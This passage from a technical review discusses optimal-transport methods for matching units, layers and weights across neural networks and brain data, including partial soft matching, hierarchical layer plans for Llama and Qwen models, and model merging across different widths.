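Precision rose most for V2d and V3v, from 0.833 to 0.971, but the plan kept only 42% of the voxels. Correctly matched voxels fell from 83% of the total to 41%, so the plan discarded about as many correct matches as it kept, a loss that precision doesn't measure.

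For 11 of the 15 pairs, the L-curve kept at least 95% of the voxels. This looks like a choice at the end of the range, which is a warning sign, but the similarity may be partly superficial because a voxel counts as kept even if the plan matches only a little of its mass.

### Ranking units by how well they match

A standard way to look for the best-matched units is to correlate each unit with its partners and sort the results. Kapoor and colleagues tested this on an early, a middle and a late layer of two ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet from different seeds. They compared three rankings by removing the lowest-ranked units and measuring the alignment of the rest.

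Their reference was a brute-force ranking that temporarily removes each unit in turn, refits the soft matching, permanently drops the unit whose removal helps most, and starts again. They give its running time as O(n⁴ log n), but that covers only one pass over the units. The procedure makes a new pass after each permanent removal, so a complete ranking of 512 channels takes 131,328 refits.

The correlation ranking needs only one standard plan, but it performed poorly. Partial soft matching, which needs one fit for each value of s, came very close to the brute-force result. The same pattern held for voxels in the six visual areas.

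A small example shows how the correlation ranking can go wrong:

| | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| x₂ | 0.6 | 0 |

A standard plan must use all four units. It pairs x₁ with y₂ and x₂ with y₁, because 0.6 + 0.6 is more than 0.9 + 0. Every unit then has a correlation of 0.6 with its partner, so the ranking can't identify x₁ and y₁ as the best match. If it kept x₂ and y₂, the remaining score would be 0. Partial matching with s = 1/2 pairs x₁ with y₁. The standard plan fails because it has to give x₂ and y₂ partners, which changes the partners of x₁ and y₁ too.

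Partial plans produce a consistent ranking because raising s never requires reducing any unit's matched mass, although the unit's partners may change. Each unit therefore enters the matching at some value of s, and the best-matched units enter first. The close agreement with brute force shows that partial matching finds this order with little computation, but it doesn't independently validate the order, since both methods optimise nearly the same score.

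Maximally exciting images provide a more independent check. An algorithm makes each one by adjusting an image step by step until a chosen channel responds as strongly as possible. Kapoor and colleagues generated these images for the top and bottom 10% of units, ranked by match quality, in two layers of the ResNet-18 networks. Well-matched pairs produced nearly identical images, while poorly matched units produced different patterns. The similarity is stronger evidence than the difference, because the matching used responses to photographs rather than these synthetic images, and any two unrelated units would be expected to produce different images. The comparison relies on displayed examples, without a numerical measure of their similarity.

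The transport plan does not show why a unit is unmatched. In brain data, a low noise ceiling suggests that measurement noise is the cause, whereas a reliable voxel with no match may reflect a real difference between two people. Artificial networks have no measurement noise, so their unmatched units are more likely to be inactive, to represent something the other network lacks, or to mix shared features differently.

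### Recovering the triangle inequality

Partial soft matching remains symmetric but loses the triangle inequality. With X and Z from the dummy-unit example, let Y be the three units that Z has and X lacks. At s = 1/2, the distance is 0 from X to Z and 0 from Z to Y, but 0.5 from X to Y. Semi-matching violates the inequality in the same way. The example also shows that a distance of 0 no longer means that two populations have the same tuning curves in the same proportions.

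Both problems come from fixing the unmatched share in advance, as Raghvendra, Shirzadian and Zhang (2024), in *A New Robust Partial p-Wasserstein-Based Metric for Comparing Distributions*, explain. Their alternative treats the unmatched share as part of the distance. If W(m) is the root-mean-square transport cost when the plan moves only a mass of m, without dividing by m, the new distance is the smallest ε for which

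W(1 − ε) ≤ kε.

The constant k determines how leaving mass unmatched is weighted against moving it. At k = 0 the distance is the share of mass without an exact copy, and for large k it approaches the ordinary Wasserstein distance divided by k. The definition assumes that no two points are more than 1 apart, which holds for normalised tuning curves after halving their distances. With k = 1, the distances in the example become 0.31 from X to Z, 0.31 from Z to Y and 0.5 from X to Y, so the route through Z is no longer shorter than the direct one.

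The proof joins two partial transport plans. If one leaves ε₁ of the mass unmatched and the other ε₂, at least 1 − ε₁ − ε₂ can move through both, with a total transport cost of no more than k(ε₁ + ε₂). The new distance also limits the influence of outliers. Replacing 1% of one population with outliers can change the new distance by at most 0.01, but can change the 2-Wasserstein distance by as much as 0.1.

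Raghvendra and colleagues tested their metric on image retrieval, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest it as a future extension for neural populations. A related construction in *Metric properties of partial and robust Gromov-Wasserstein distances* (2024) also satisfies the triangle inequality. Gromov-Wasserstein distances compare the distances between points within each population, so the two populations need not share a space.

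### Mutual nearest neighbours

A simpler method leaves units out without requiring a value for s. It keeps a pair only if each unit is the other's most correlated unit. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compared image classifiers and image generators using a looser version, which required each unit to be among the other's five nearest. It typically found about 50 shared visual concepts, and the matched units that represent them became known as Rosetta neurons.

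In the example with correlations of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0, the method keeps only x₁ and y₁, as partial matching does. In the simulation with 120 and 190 units, it would keep the 100 true pairs, if they correlate strongly, and about six chance pairs of noise units. Chance pairs can be a serious problem because the method sets no minimum correlation. Between two layers of 512 noise units each, with independent correlations, about 256 pairs would be mutual nearest neighbours.

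Dravid and colleagues therefore tested how many pairs arise without shared learning. They used the strict version of the rule on the feed-forward neurons of models with up to 30 billion parameters. When they shuffled the inputs of one model, only about 20 to 100 pairs remained. Untrained networks also gave few. The table shows the counts for pairs of Pythia language models that differ only in their seeds:

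| Parameters | Neurons per model | Pairs before training | Pairs after training | Share of neurons paired after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 51 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 101 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 143 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 97 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 106 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The number of pairs after training grows roughly as N^0.68, where N is the number of neurons, so ten times as many neurons give about 4.8 times as many pairs. Across several families of language and vision models, the exponents lay between about 0.5 and 0.7, but the vision model DINOv3 showed no clear trend, perhaps because its training constrains intermediate representations.

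To explain the power law, Dravid and colleagues assume that a network has more features than neurons and a limited budget for separating them. The importance of the r-th feature falls as r^(−β), with β > 1. Let aᵣ be the variance that this feature contributes to its best neuron, divided by the variance from everything else. The network maximises

Σᵣ r^(−β) log(1 + aᵣ), subject to Σᵣ aᵣ ≤ κN,

where κ is a constant. The logarithm gives diminishing returns for separating a feature that is already clean. The solution is aᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1 up to a cutoff r₀, and 0 beyond it. Since r₀ grows as N^(1/β), the number of well-separated features grows more slowly than the number of neurons.

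The value of aᵣ also determines how well two networks match. If both networks separate a feature equally well and mix it with unrelated material, their best neurons for that feature correlate at aᵣ/(1 + aᵣ), which is 0.5 when aᵣ = 1. The measured exponents correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2, but Dravid and colleagues did not measure β separately. The account also depends on superposition, but Cammarata disputes that superposition explains mixed neurons.

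The paired neurons appear to matter for a model's predictions. In a Pythia model with 36,864 neurons, Dravid and colleagues switched off 2,672 that had a partner in GPT-2. Switching them off harmed its predictions much more than switching off the same number of unpaired neurons from the same layers. In larger models, the paired neurons responded more often to specialised text such as code and mathematics. One paired neuron in a model with 6.9 billion parameters identified JavaScript among six programming languages with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.98. An unpaired neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09.

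A neuron without a mutual nearest neighbour may still have a counterpart. Suppose each network has ten nearly identical neurons for the same feature, with small random differences between their correlations. Only about five pairs would be mutual nearest neighbours, although all 20 neurons match well. If larger models contain more of these near-duplicates, that would explain part of the falling share in the table. Partial soft matching would keep the duplicates, but for the largest models in the table it would require solving for 9.7 billion unknowns. The nearest-neighbour search can process the correlations in blocks, which let Dravid and colleagues apply it to models with about two million neurons.

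## Matching language models that differ in width and depth

Soft matching compares one layer with another, but two language models usually differ in depth as well as width. Llama-3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, has 16 layers of 2,048 units, and the 3B version has 28 layers of 3,072. A researcher has to decide which layers to compare before matching their units.

### Why the best partner depends on the direction

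The usual approach scores every pair of layers and gives each layer its best partner. This is semi-matching applied to layers, and it has the same weakness. Suppose model X has two layers, model Y has three, and the cost of a pair is one minus its soft matching score:

| | Y₁ | Y₂ | Y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| X₂ | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Y₂ is the best match for both layers of X, so Y₁ and Y₃ are not matched in this direction. In the other direction, the best match for Y₁ is X₁, and the best match for both Y₂ and Y₃ is X₂. The matches are not all mutual, since X₁ is matched to Y₂ but Y₂ is matched to X₂. The average cost is 0.35 from X to Y and 0.43 from Y to X, so the two models have no single score. Some asymmetry is unavoidable when the depths differ. For example, if one model has 28 layers and the other has 16, at most 16 of the 28 can be in mutual pairs.

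### Soft matching at two levels

In *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Hierarchical Optimal Transport*, Shah and Khosla (2025) also match the layers softly. They call the method hierarchical optimal transport, or multi-level optimal transport in another version of the paper.

The inner level is ordinary soft matching. For layer l of X and layer m of Y, it finds the unit plan Qₗₘ with the lowest average cost, where the cost of two units is one minus their correlation. These lowest costs fill a table like the one above. The outer level then treats layers as if they were units. Each of X's L layers has mass 1/L, each of Y's M layers has mass 1/M, and the method finds the cheapest layer plan P. In the example, that plan is:

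| | Y₁ | Y₂ | Y₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/2 |
| X₂ | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Total | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Each layer of Y must receive its third of the mass from X₁, X₂ or both. Per unit of mass, using X₁ instead of X₂ lowers the cost by 0.2 at Y₁ but raises it by 0.1 at Y₂ and 0.3 at Y₃. X₁ therefore supplies all of Y₁'s mass and sends its remaining 1/6 to Y₂. The total cost is 0.45 in both directions.

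The layer plan depends only on the differences between the rows. If both costs in the Y₂ column rose by 0.4, the best partners of X₁ and X₂ would change to Y₁ and Y₃, but the layer plan would stay the same. A layer's general similarity to other layers therefore has no effect at the outer level, which prevents one broadly similar layer from being matched to all the others.

For the same reason, mass does not measure similarity. X₁ sends twice as much mass to Y₁ as to Y₂, although it matches Y₂ better. Shah and Khosla describe an entry of P as the fraction of one layer's representation that another layer explains, but the method doesn't measure that fraction.

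To score the match, they rebuild each layer of X from the layers of Y:

X̂ₗ = L · Σₘ Pₗₘ Yₘ Qₗₘᵀ.

In the example, two-thirds of the weight in X₁'s reconstruction goes to units of Y₁ and one-third to units of Y₂. The score is the correlation between each unit and its reconstruction on held-out data, averaged over units and then over layers. This blended score therefore differs from the soft matching score of Khosla and Williams.

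### Six pairs of language models

Shah and Khosla tested the method on Llama-3.2 models and on Qwen-2.5 models, which come from Alibaba. They ran 2,552 prompts through each model, averaged every unit's activations over the tokens of a prompt, and held out 20% of the prompts for scoring. They compared the full method with three alternatives:

- Best pairwise matching rebuilds each layer from the one layer with the lowest inner cost.
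- The top-layer version keeps the layer plan but uses only the partner layer with the most mass.
- The shuffled version randomly permutes the rows of the layer plan, so that each layer gets another layer's partners. It still uses the best unit plan for each new pair of layers.

| Models | Layers | Full method | Shuffled | Top layer only | Best pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, Llama 3B | 16, 28 | 0.558 | 0.510 | 0.502 | 0.505 |
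| Qwen 0.5B, Qwen 3B | 24, 36 | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.467 | 0.477 |
| Qwen 0.5B, Llama 1B | 24, 16 | 0.522 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.511 |
| Qwen 0.5B, Llama 3B | 24, 28 | 0.531 | 0.513 | 0.498 | 0.524 |
| Llama 1B, Qwen 3B | 16, 36 | 0.432 | 0.411 | 0.345 | 0.380 |
| Llama 3B, Qwen 3B | 28, 36 | 0.383 | 0.374 | 0.338 | 0.346 |

The full method has the highest score in every row, with an average of 0.489 against 0.457 for best pairwise matching.

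Scores from different rows are not comparable, because the models' widths affect how much blending takes place. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists a width of 896 for Qwen 0.5B and 2,048 for both Llama 1B and Qwen 3B. The unit plans between Llama 1B and Qwen 3B are therefore strict pairings. Each unit of Qwen 0.5B has at least three partners in any layer of the larger models, and blending partners tends to raise the correlation. The lower score for Llama 1B and Qwen 3B therefore needn't mean they have less in common.

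Linear regression from the best single layer scored much higher, between 0.69 and 0.85. Much of what the models share is therefore not aligned with single units.

### How much of the gain comes from averaging

The shuffled version averages 0.467 and beats best pairwise matching in four of the six pairs, although it should do badly if the choice of layers is important. Shah and Khosla expected it to perform reasonably well because it still matches the units of each reassigned pair as well as possible. That doesn't explain why it beats best pairwise matching, which also matches units as well as possible and uses the best layer instead of a random one. The shuffled version's advantage is that it mixes several layers.

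Mixing layers can raise a correlation, just as blending within a layer can. Suppose a unit has one partner in each of several layers, each partner has a correlation of 0.5 with it, and the partners' remaining variation is independent. The average of two partners then has a correlation of 0.63 with the unit, and the average of three has 0.71.

The top-layer version supports this explanation. It scores below best pairwise matching in every row, so the layer plan doesn't find better single partners. Using only one layer lowers the full method's average score by 0.047, about twice the 0.022 lost by shuffling. The loss grows with the number of layers in the mixture. The formula for the fewest entries in a plan implies that a layer of Qwen 0.5B has an average of at least 1.3 partner layers in Llama 1B, and restricting it to one lowers the score by 0.020. A layer of Llama 1B has an average of at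 least 3 in Qwen 3B, and the same restriction lowers the score by 0.087. The other four pairs fall between these two in both number of partners and loss.

The structure of transformers helps explain why the wrong layers do so well. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, describe how each layer adds its output to the residual stream instead of replacing what is there. Neighbouring layers therefore share much of the same signal. They also found that layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B contributed much less than those in the first.

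Shah and Khosla's brain comparison involved no mixing. They treated the visual areas V1 to V4 of four people from the Natural Scenes Dataset as layers. With four areas on each side, the layer plan is a strict pairing, and it matched every area with its counterpart. The scores were 0.20 to 0.24, almost the same as for best pairwise matching, but shuffling lowered them to between 0.11 and 0.14. The contrast with the language models is only suggestive, because brain areas may also differ more than neighbouring layers do. Rebuilding each language model layer from an equal mixture of all the other model's layers would show more directly how well averaging alone can do.

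### Early layers match early layers

The full method still beats the shuffled version in all six pairs of language models, so the choice of layers makes some difference. Shah and Khosla's main evidence for their layer plans is that early layers match early layers and late layers match late ones. To measure this, they scale both models' depths to run from 0 to 1 and compute a score of 1 minus the average difference in depth between matched layers. The plan for two layers against three scores 0.83, and the best pairwise choices from X to Y score 0.5.

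For the language models, the layer plans score between 0.83 and 0.96, while a plan that spread every layer's mass evenly would score about 0.65. The method doesn't favor matching layers in order, so these scores are evidence that layers at similar relative depths match best. Best pairwise matching scores only 0.59 to 0.67 in four pairs, but it scores 0.80 and 0.93 in the other two, so the paper's claim that pairwise matching lacks this structure is too strong.

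Measures that don't compare individual units give the same order of layers. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, recorded which of 2,048 texts had the most similar activations at each layer of 24 language models. In every pair of models, these results agreed more between layers at similar relative depths than between other layers. Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the 14B version, and these also worked best between layers at similar relative depths. An ordered layer plan is evidence that layers correspond, but it doesn't show that their individual units do.

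Shah and Khosla also conclude that deeper models spread over several layers what shallower models do in one, but their layer plans can't establish this. When the layers within each model have equal mass, any two depths allow only one perfectly ordered plan. If the depths differ substantially, that plan always spreads each layer of the shallower model over consecutive layers of the deeper one. Wolfram and Schein found that the real correspondence can be uneven, which such a plan cannot represent. Between an 80-layer Llama model and a 32-layer Mistral model, the early layers corresponded almost one to one, while many middle layers of the larger model corresponded to only a few in the smaller.

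*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) provides better evidence for mixtures of layers. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained a small network to predict one language model's activations from another's, without requiring it to use every source layer equally. Across 42 ordered pairs of models, each target layer still drew on a band of source layers at roughly similar relative depths. Predictions were worse when the network could use only one source layer, although averaging may have helped here as well.

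They also tested Shah and Khosla's method, using the activations at each prompt's last token. The reconstruction was closest to the correct prompt's real activations for only 3 to 4% of the 300 test prompts, compared with 81 to 85% for their own method. When they instead started from the real activations and looked for the nearest reconstruction, they found the correct one 34 to 43% of the time. The gap between the two search directions may arise because blending reduces amplitude, which pulls reconstructions towards the average and makes a few typical prompts the nearest neighbours of many others.

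The gap was much smaller in a practical test. Sudakov and colleagues took a probe, a linear classifier trained to detect wrong answers from one model's activations, and applied it to activations translated from another model. The probe's AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection, was 0.64 to 0.65 with Shah and Khosla's method, 0.66 to 0.69 with Sudakov and colleagues' method, and 0.59 to 0.61 with layer-by-layer linear regression. *Transport and Merge* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar two-level plan to merge language models with different architectures.

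### Rotating a layer before matching it

Shah and Khosla also developed a rotation-invariant variant, since the residual stream may have no privileged axes. For each pair of layers, it looks for a rotation or reflection R and a unit plan Q that minimise

‖XₗRₗₘ − YₘQₗₘᵀ‖².

The algorithm alternates between two steps. It finds Q by soft matching while R is fixed, then finds R as in the Procrustes distance while Q is fixed. The remaining errors become the costs for the layer plan.

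The unit plan now matches the original units of Y with the columns of XₗRₗₘ, each of which can mix all the units in layer l. Every pair of layers has its own rotation, so the seventh column is a different mixture for each layer of Y. When the widths are equal, the pairing is meaningless because a rotation or reflection can undo any reordering of the units, so every strict pairing can reach the same error with a suitable R. In the two-unit example with a 45-degree rotation, the variant would find a perfect match under either pairing.

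In ten comparisons of vision transformers from the DINOv2 and ViT-MAE families, the original method beat best pairwise matching only five times, with scores from 0.15 to 0.59. The rotation-invariant variant scored 0.58 to 0.85. Its pairwise counterpart scored at most 0.60, but that baseline seems to have failed. Its order score was 0.50 in all ten comparisons, which is the result when every layer is matched to the same layer of the other model, either the first or the last.

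The variant required too much computation for the main language-model experiment. Even without rotation, comparing Llama 3B with Qwen 3B takes 1,008 inner matchings, each with 6.3 million unknowns. Using a random sample of units reduces the computation. When Shah and Khosla kept only 10% of Llama 1B's units, the variant still reconstructed Qwen 0.5B with a score of nearly 0.5.

### When a unit has partners in several layers

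An interpreter who looks for one Llama 1B unit in Llama 3B will find its mass split among at least four partners, two in each of two layers. Because the models differ in depth, any one layer can receive at most four-sevenths of the unit's mass. Because they differ in width, any one partner can receive at most two-thirds of its layer's share, or 38% of the unit's total mass. As within a single layer, the sizes of the models force this split, so it isn't evidence that the larger model distributes the unit's function.

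A unit's partners may not be distinct, either, because the residual stream carries values forward, so unit 900 in layer 11 may respond almost exactly like unit 900 in layer 12. If the partners have the same unit number in neighbouring layers, the plan has probably matched the same axes of the residual stream twice. If the numbers change, the cause may be a near tie, since the method solves each inner matching separately, without keeping a unit's partners consistent across layers.

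The correlations with individual partners on held-out prompts are again more informative. If a unit's correlation is high in one layer of the larger model and much lower in earlier layers, the larger model may first compute the matching signal at that depth. Feed-forward neurons would suit this analysis better than the residual stream, because each layer computes its neurons afresh.

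## Merging the weights of networks of different width

Two units can respond alike but affect the next layer differently, because a unit's incoming weights determine when it responds and its outgoing weights determine how that response affects the next layer. Merging two networks tests whether matched units are similar in both respects. If the units are interchangeable, a researcher can rewrite one network's weights in terms of the other's units, average the two sets of weights, and get a single network that still works.

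### Rewriting one network in another's units

The standard method comes from Singh and Jaggi (2019), in *Model Fusion via Optimal Transport*, which appeared in its final form in 2020. It requires networks of equal depth but not of equal width. Suppose network A is to be merged into network B. A's weights for one layer form a matrix W_A, with a row for each unit in that layer and a column for each unit in the previous layer. A row holds one unit's incoming weights, and a column holds one unit's outgoing weights. In each layer, the algorithm takes four steps:

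1. Rewrite the columns of W_A with the previous layer's transport plan, so that each B unit gets a weighted average of its A partners' outgoing weights.
2. Find the current layer's plan from the distances between units' activations or between their incoming weights.
3. Rewrite the rows with this plan, so that each B unit gets a weighted average of its A partners' incoming weights.
4. Average the result with W_B.

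If P₀ and P are the plans for the previous and current layers, and D₀ and D are diagonal matrices of their column sums, the first three steps give

W̃_A = D⁻¹ Pᵀ W_A P₀ D₀⁻¹.

Dividing by the column sums is necessary because each column of a plan adds up to 1/N_B, but the weights in an average must add up to 1. The pixels and the output classes have the same order in both networks, so they need no matching.

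The activation-based version uses raw activations before the nonlinearity, so its plan also depends on the scale of the responses, unlike a plan based on correlations. Singh and Jaggi typically used 100 to 400 images to compute the plan.

### When splitting a unit is exact

A wide layer can reproduce a narrow one exactly. Suppose a unit has response h and an outgoing weight of 4, so it contributes 4h to the next layer. Two copies with the same incoming weights as the original, each with an outgoing weight of 2, contribute 2h + 2h = 4h, so replacing the unit with them leaves the network's function unchanged for any nonlinearity.

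The formula above doesn't do this. With one unit in A and two in B, the plan's entries are both 1/2, and so are its column sums. Each copy therefore gets an outgoing weight of 4, and together they contribute 8h. *Partial Fusion of Neural Networks* (Morelli and Eckstein, 2026) avoids the problem by dividing by the row sums when rewriting incoming weights. Each copy's incoming weights are then half the original values, and its outgoing weight is still 4. Halving a ReLU's input halves its output, so the total is 4h again.

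Splitting is exact only if each unit in the wide layer takes its weights from a single unit in the narrow one. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) call such a split a semi-permutation in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. An extreme transport plan always provides one if the narrow width divides the wide width, as with 64 and 512. With two narrow units and three wide ones, however, the plan makes y₂ a mixture of x₁ and x₂. If x₁ and x₂ have outgoing weights a₁ and a₂, the effective outgoing weight of x₁ changes from a₁ to (5/6)a₁ + (1/6)a₂, even in a layer without a nonlinearity.

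Reducing a wide layer to fewer units usually loses information. Suppose two ReLU units receive inputs p and q, and each has an outgoing weight of 2. If p = 2 and q = −2, their responses are 2 and 0, and together they contribute 4. A merged unit with the average of their incoming weights receives 0 and contributes nothing, whatever its outgoing weight. If p = 2 and q = 4, a merged unit with an outgoing weight of 4 contributes 12, as the pair does. But if the original outgoing weights were 1 and 3, the pair would contribute 14. Even when two units respond similarly, merging them is therefore exact only if their responses are identical or their outgoing weights also agree.

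### Merging a teacher into a smaller student

Singh and Jaggi merged a wide VGG11 image classifier, the teacher, into narrower versions of the same design, the students. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each network classified correctly, before and after fine-tuning (further training):

| Student's width | Teacher | Student | Merged | Student, fine-tuned | Merged, fine-tuned |
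|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 of teacher's | 91.22 | 90.66 | 86.73 | 90.67 | 90.89 |
| 1/8 of teacher's | 91.22 | 89.38 | 88.40 | 89.64 | 89.85 |

Without fine-tuning, merging made both students worse. With fine-tuning, the merged networks beat the fine-tuned students by about 0.2 percentage points, or roughly 20 of the 10,000 test images.

Even the smaller merged network's 88.40% accuracy is weak evidence that its units matched the teacher's. The published formula averages the outgoing weights of about eight teacher units instead of adding them, which makes the teacher's contribution too small. If that contribution were zero, the merge would halve all the student's weights. In a ReLU network without biases, this shrinks every output by the same factor and leaves every classification unchanged. A merged network can therefore be accurate because the merge barely changed the student's classifications.

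The method worked better for repairing a pruned network. Removing 90% of the filters in one VGG11 layer lowered accuracy from 90.3% to 81.5%, and merging the original network into the pruned one raised it to 89.4%. This shows that the method can recover useful information from discarded filters. Because the remaining filters have exact counterparts in the original network, the result does not show that separately trained networks develop the same filters.

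### Soft alignment in transformers

For convolutional networks, Singh and Jaggi found that exact plans gave slightly more accurate merges than entropically regularised ones. Imfeld and colleagues found the reverse for their equally wide vision transformers. Even the regularised merge scored only about 61%, compared with about 92.3% for each of the two parent networks. Merging five networks instead of two shrank the advantage of regularisation from 36 percentage points to 3.

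Soft alignment also changes what a transformer computes before any averaging takes place. An attention head compares queries Q with keys K through the product QKᵀ. Reordering the units of both with the same permutation P has no effect, because

(QP)(KP)ᵀ = QPPᵀKᵀ = QKᵀ.

For a soft plan, PPᵀ is not the identity, so the attention scores change. Soft alignment may still have done better because it spreads the risk of a wrong match over several possible partners. If so, it would be useful for merging networks, but this would not imply that each unit's function is really divided among those partners.

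Imfeld and colleagues also merged transformers of different widths, again with soft alignment, and fine-tuned the merged networks on CIFAR-100. Merging a 384-unit network into a 192-unit one raised the smaller network's accuracy from 63.18% to 64.11%, and merging a 576-unit network into a 384-unit one raised it from 64.07% to 64.88%. The smaller networks used for comparison had finished training but had not had the same fine-tuning, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

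They left networks of different depth to future work, noting that Nguyen and colleagues had removed the equal-depth requirement for simpler networks in 2021. Cui and colleagues later used a plan over layers as well as units to merge large language models into smaller ones. In one test, they merged an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into a 1-billion-parameter model for Malaysian languages. The smaller model's average score over the five categories of a Malay knowledge test rose from 41.7% to 44.5%, and to 46.5% with further training. Merging in another 1-billion-parameter model instead raised the score to 45.9% after the same training, so most of the gain didn't depend on the larger model. Cui and colleagues changed only the most active units. They got the best results when they gave the source model a weight of 0.05 to 0.15.

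### Rotating the residual stream

Theus and colleagues aligned transformers without soft matching. They measured success by the loss barrier, the largest amount by which the loss of a weighted average of two networks exceeds the same weighted average of their losses. A barrier of zero means every weighted average of the two networks works about as well as the networks do.

They paired feed-forward units and attention heads one to one, but aligned the residual stream with a rotation or reflection. This works because RMSNorm, the normalisation step applied to the residual stream, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which depends only on the vector's length and its number of entries. Rotations and reflections change neither, so the weights that follow can undo them exactly once those weights have absorbed RMSNorm's learned scale for each unit. LayerNorm, the other common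 choice, can be rewritten as RMSNorm by moving its centring step into the neighbouring weights.

The same idea works for unequal widths. Let O be a matrix with M rows and N perpendicular columns of length 1, where M ≥ N. Multiplying an N-dimensional vector by O gives an M-dimensional vector of the same length, and multiplying by Oᵀ recovers the original because OᵀO = I. However, when M > N, the wider vector has a smaller root mean square because it has more entries, so RMSNorm scales it differently. For example, RMSNorm turns (3, 4) into about (0.85, 1.13) but turns (3, 4, 0, 0) into (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0), which is √2 times as long. Multiplying the weights that follow RMSNorm by √(N/M) corrects this.

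The alignment itself can be trained to lower the loss of mixtures near the midpoint. For equally wide vision transformers on CIFAR-10, the barrier was 1.69 with plain averaging, 0.45 when the residual stream had to be aligned by a permutation, and 0 when it could be aligned by a rotation. For small GPT-2 models, the barriers were 4.35, 1.58 and 0.41, respectively. These results fit Yamins and Nayebi's prediction that the axes of the residual stream need not match.

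Theus and colleagues aligned vision transformers with embedding widths of 256 and 512. The loss rose noticeably for mixtures of their weights near the smaller network, and only mixtures closer to the larger one showed no increase. The experiment is evidence that two residual streams can share a subspace, but it doesn't match any unit in one to units in the other.

They also learned soft permutations for attention heads and feed-forward units in networks of equal width. Training adjusted unconstrained matrices to lower the merged network's loss, and an exponential followed by Sinkhorn's algorithm turned these matrices into doubly stochastic ones. This often improved the midpoint, but the realigned network no longer computed exactly its original function. Training on the full range of mixtures preserved that function better but gave a somewhat worse midpoint.

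### Merges that need no matching

Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, showed that a successful merge doesn't require corresponding units. They averaged pairs of separately trained networks of equal width, without aligning them. At 16 times the usual width, merging two VGG-11 networks lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Pairing their units before merging lowered it by 7.0 points, though with large variation between runs. Randomly reordering the units of very wide networks before merging did little harm.

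In such networks, the two sets of weights can operate side by side. If z_A and z_B are the previous layer's activations, the merged layer computes

½(W_A + W_B) · ½(z_A + z_B).

When W_A barely responds to z_B, and W_B barely responds to z_A, this reduces to ¼(W_A z_A + W_B z_B). The merged network then behaves like an ensemble, combining the outputs of two separate networks, and the units it merges need not have anything in common. Ito and colleagues attribute this to low-rank weight matrices, which use only a small part of a wide layer's space.

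Small gains at low mixing weights, like those of Cui and colleagues, can't by themselves confirm a transport plan, because language models have shown small gains without any matching of units. In *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging*, Fan, Hou and colleagues (2026) merged Qwen models of different sizes by either padding the smaller model, mostly with zeros, or truncating the larger one. Mixing 2% or 4% of a padded 14-billion-parameter model into a 32-billion-parameter model raised the larger model's average benchmark score from 0.742 to 0.753. Mixing a small share of a truncated 32-billion-parameter model into a 3-billion-parameter model raised the smaller model's average from 0.546 to 0.572. Choosing the best of several mixing ratios by benchmark performance probably exaggerates these gains. Mixtures close to half and half often failed completely.

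Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?*, consider direct averaging ill-posed for models from different families. They instead match modules by role, such as query or key weights, and train a separate network to transfer updates between them, so they don't need to determine which units correspond.

### Merging as evidence about units

At ordinary widths, matching neurons before averaging improves accuracy. When Singh and Jaggi averaged two equally wide VGG11 networks, accuracy was 17.02% without alignment and 85.98% with it. For ResNet18, it was 18.49% and 77.00%. This is good evidence that the transport plans pair units with related functions. It isn't evidence for soft correspondences, because an exact plan between networks of equal width is a one-to-one matching.

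Morelli and Eckstein's results suggest that some units correspond much better than others. They merged two equally wide ResNet-18 networks trained on different mixes of CIFAR-10 classes. Merging all the units gave 66.4% accuracy, while merging only the most similar ones and keeping enough separate to make each layer 20% wider gave 79.2%. The extra units also add capacity, so a comparison with keeping the same number of randomly chosen units separate would isolate the effect of match quality.

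The evidence for soft correspondences between networks of unequal width is weak. Plain averaging is impossible when the widths differ, but a researcher could create a baseline by shuffling the units in the transport plan, keeping the same row and column sums, and merging with the same mixing weight. The original plan would have to outperform the shuffled one to show that the particular partners matter. Even then, regularised plans could perform better because averaging over partners reduces errors, so the comparison should also include a plan that gives each unit in the wider layer a single partner.

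A failed merge is not strong evidence against a match either. In Theus and colleagues' vision transformers of equal width, an alignment based only on the weights left a barrier of 0.36 on CIFAR-10. Further training removed the barrier but left the pairs of feed-forward units and attention heads essentially unchanged. The improvement came mainly from a better rotation of the residual stream, so the imperfect merge and the successful one used essentially the same unit matches.
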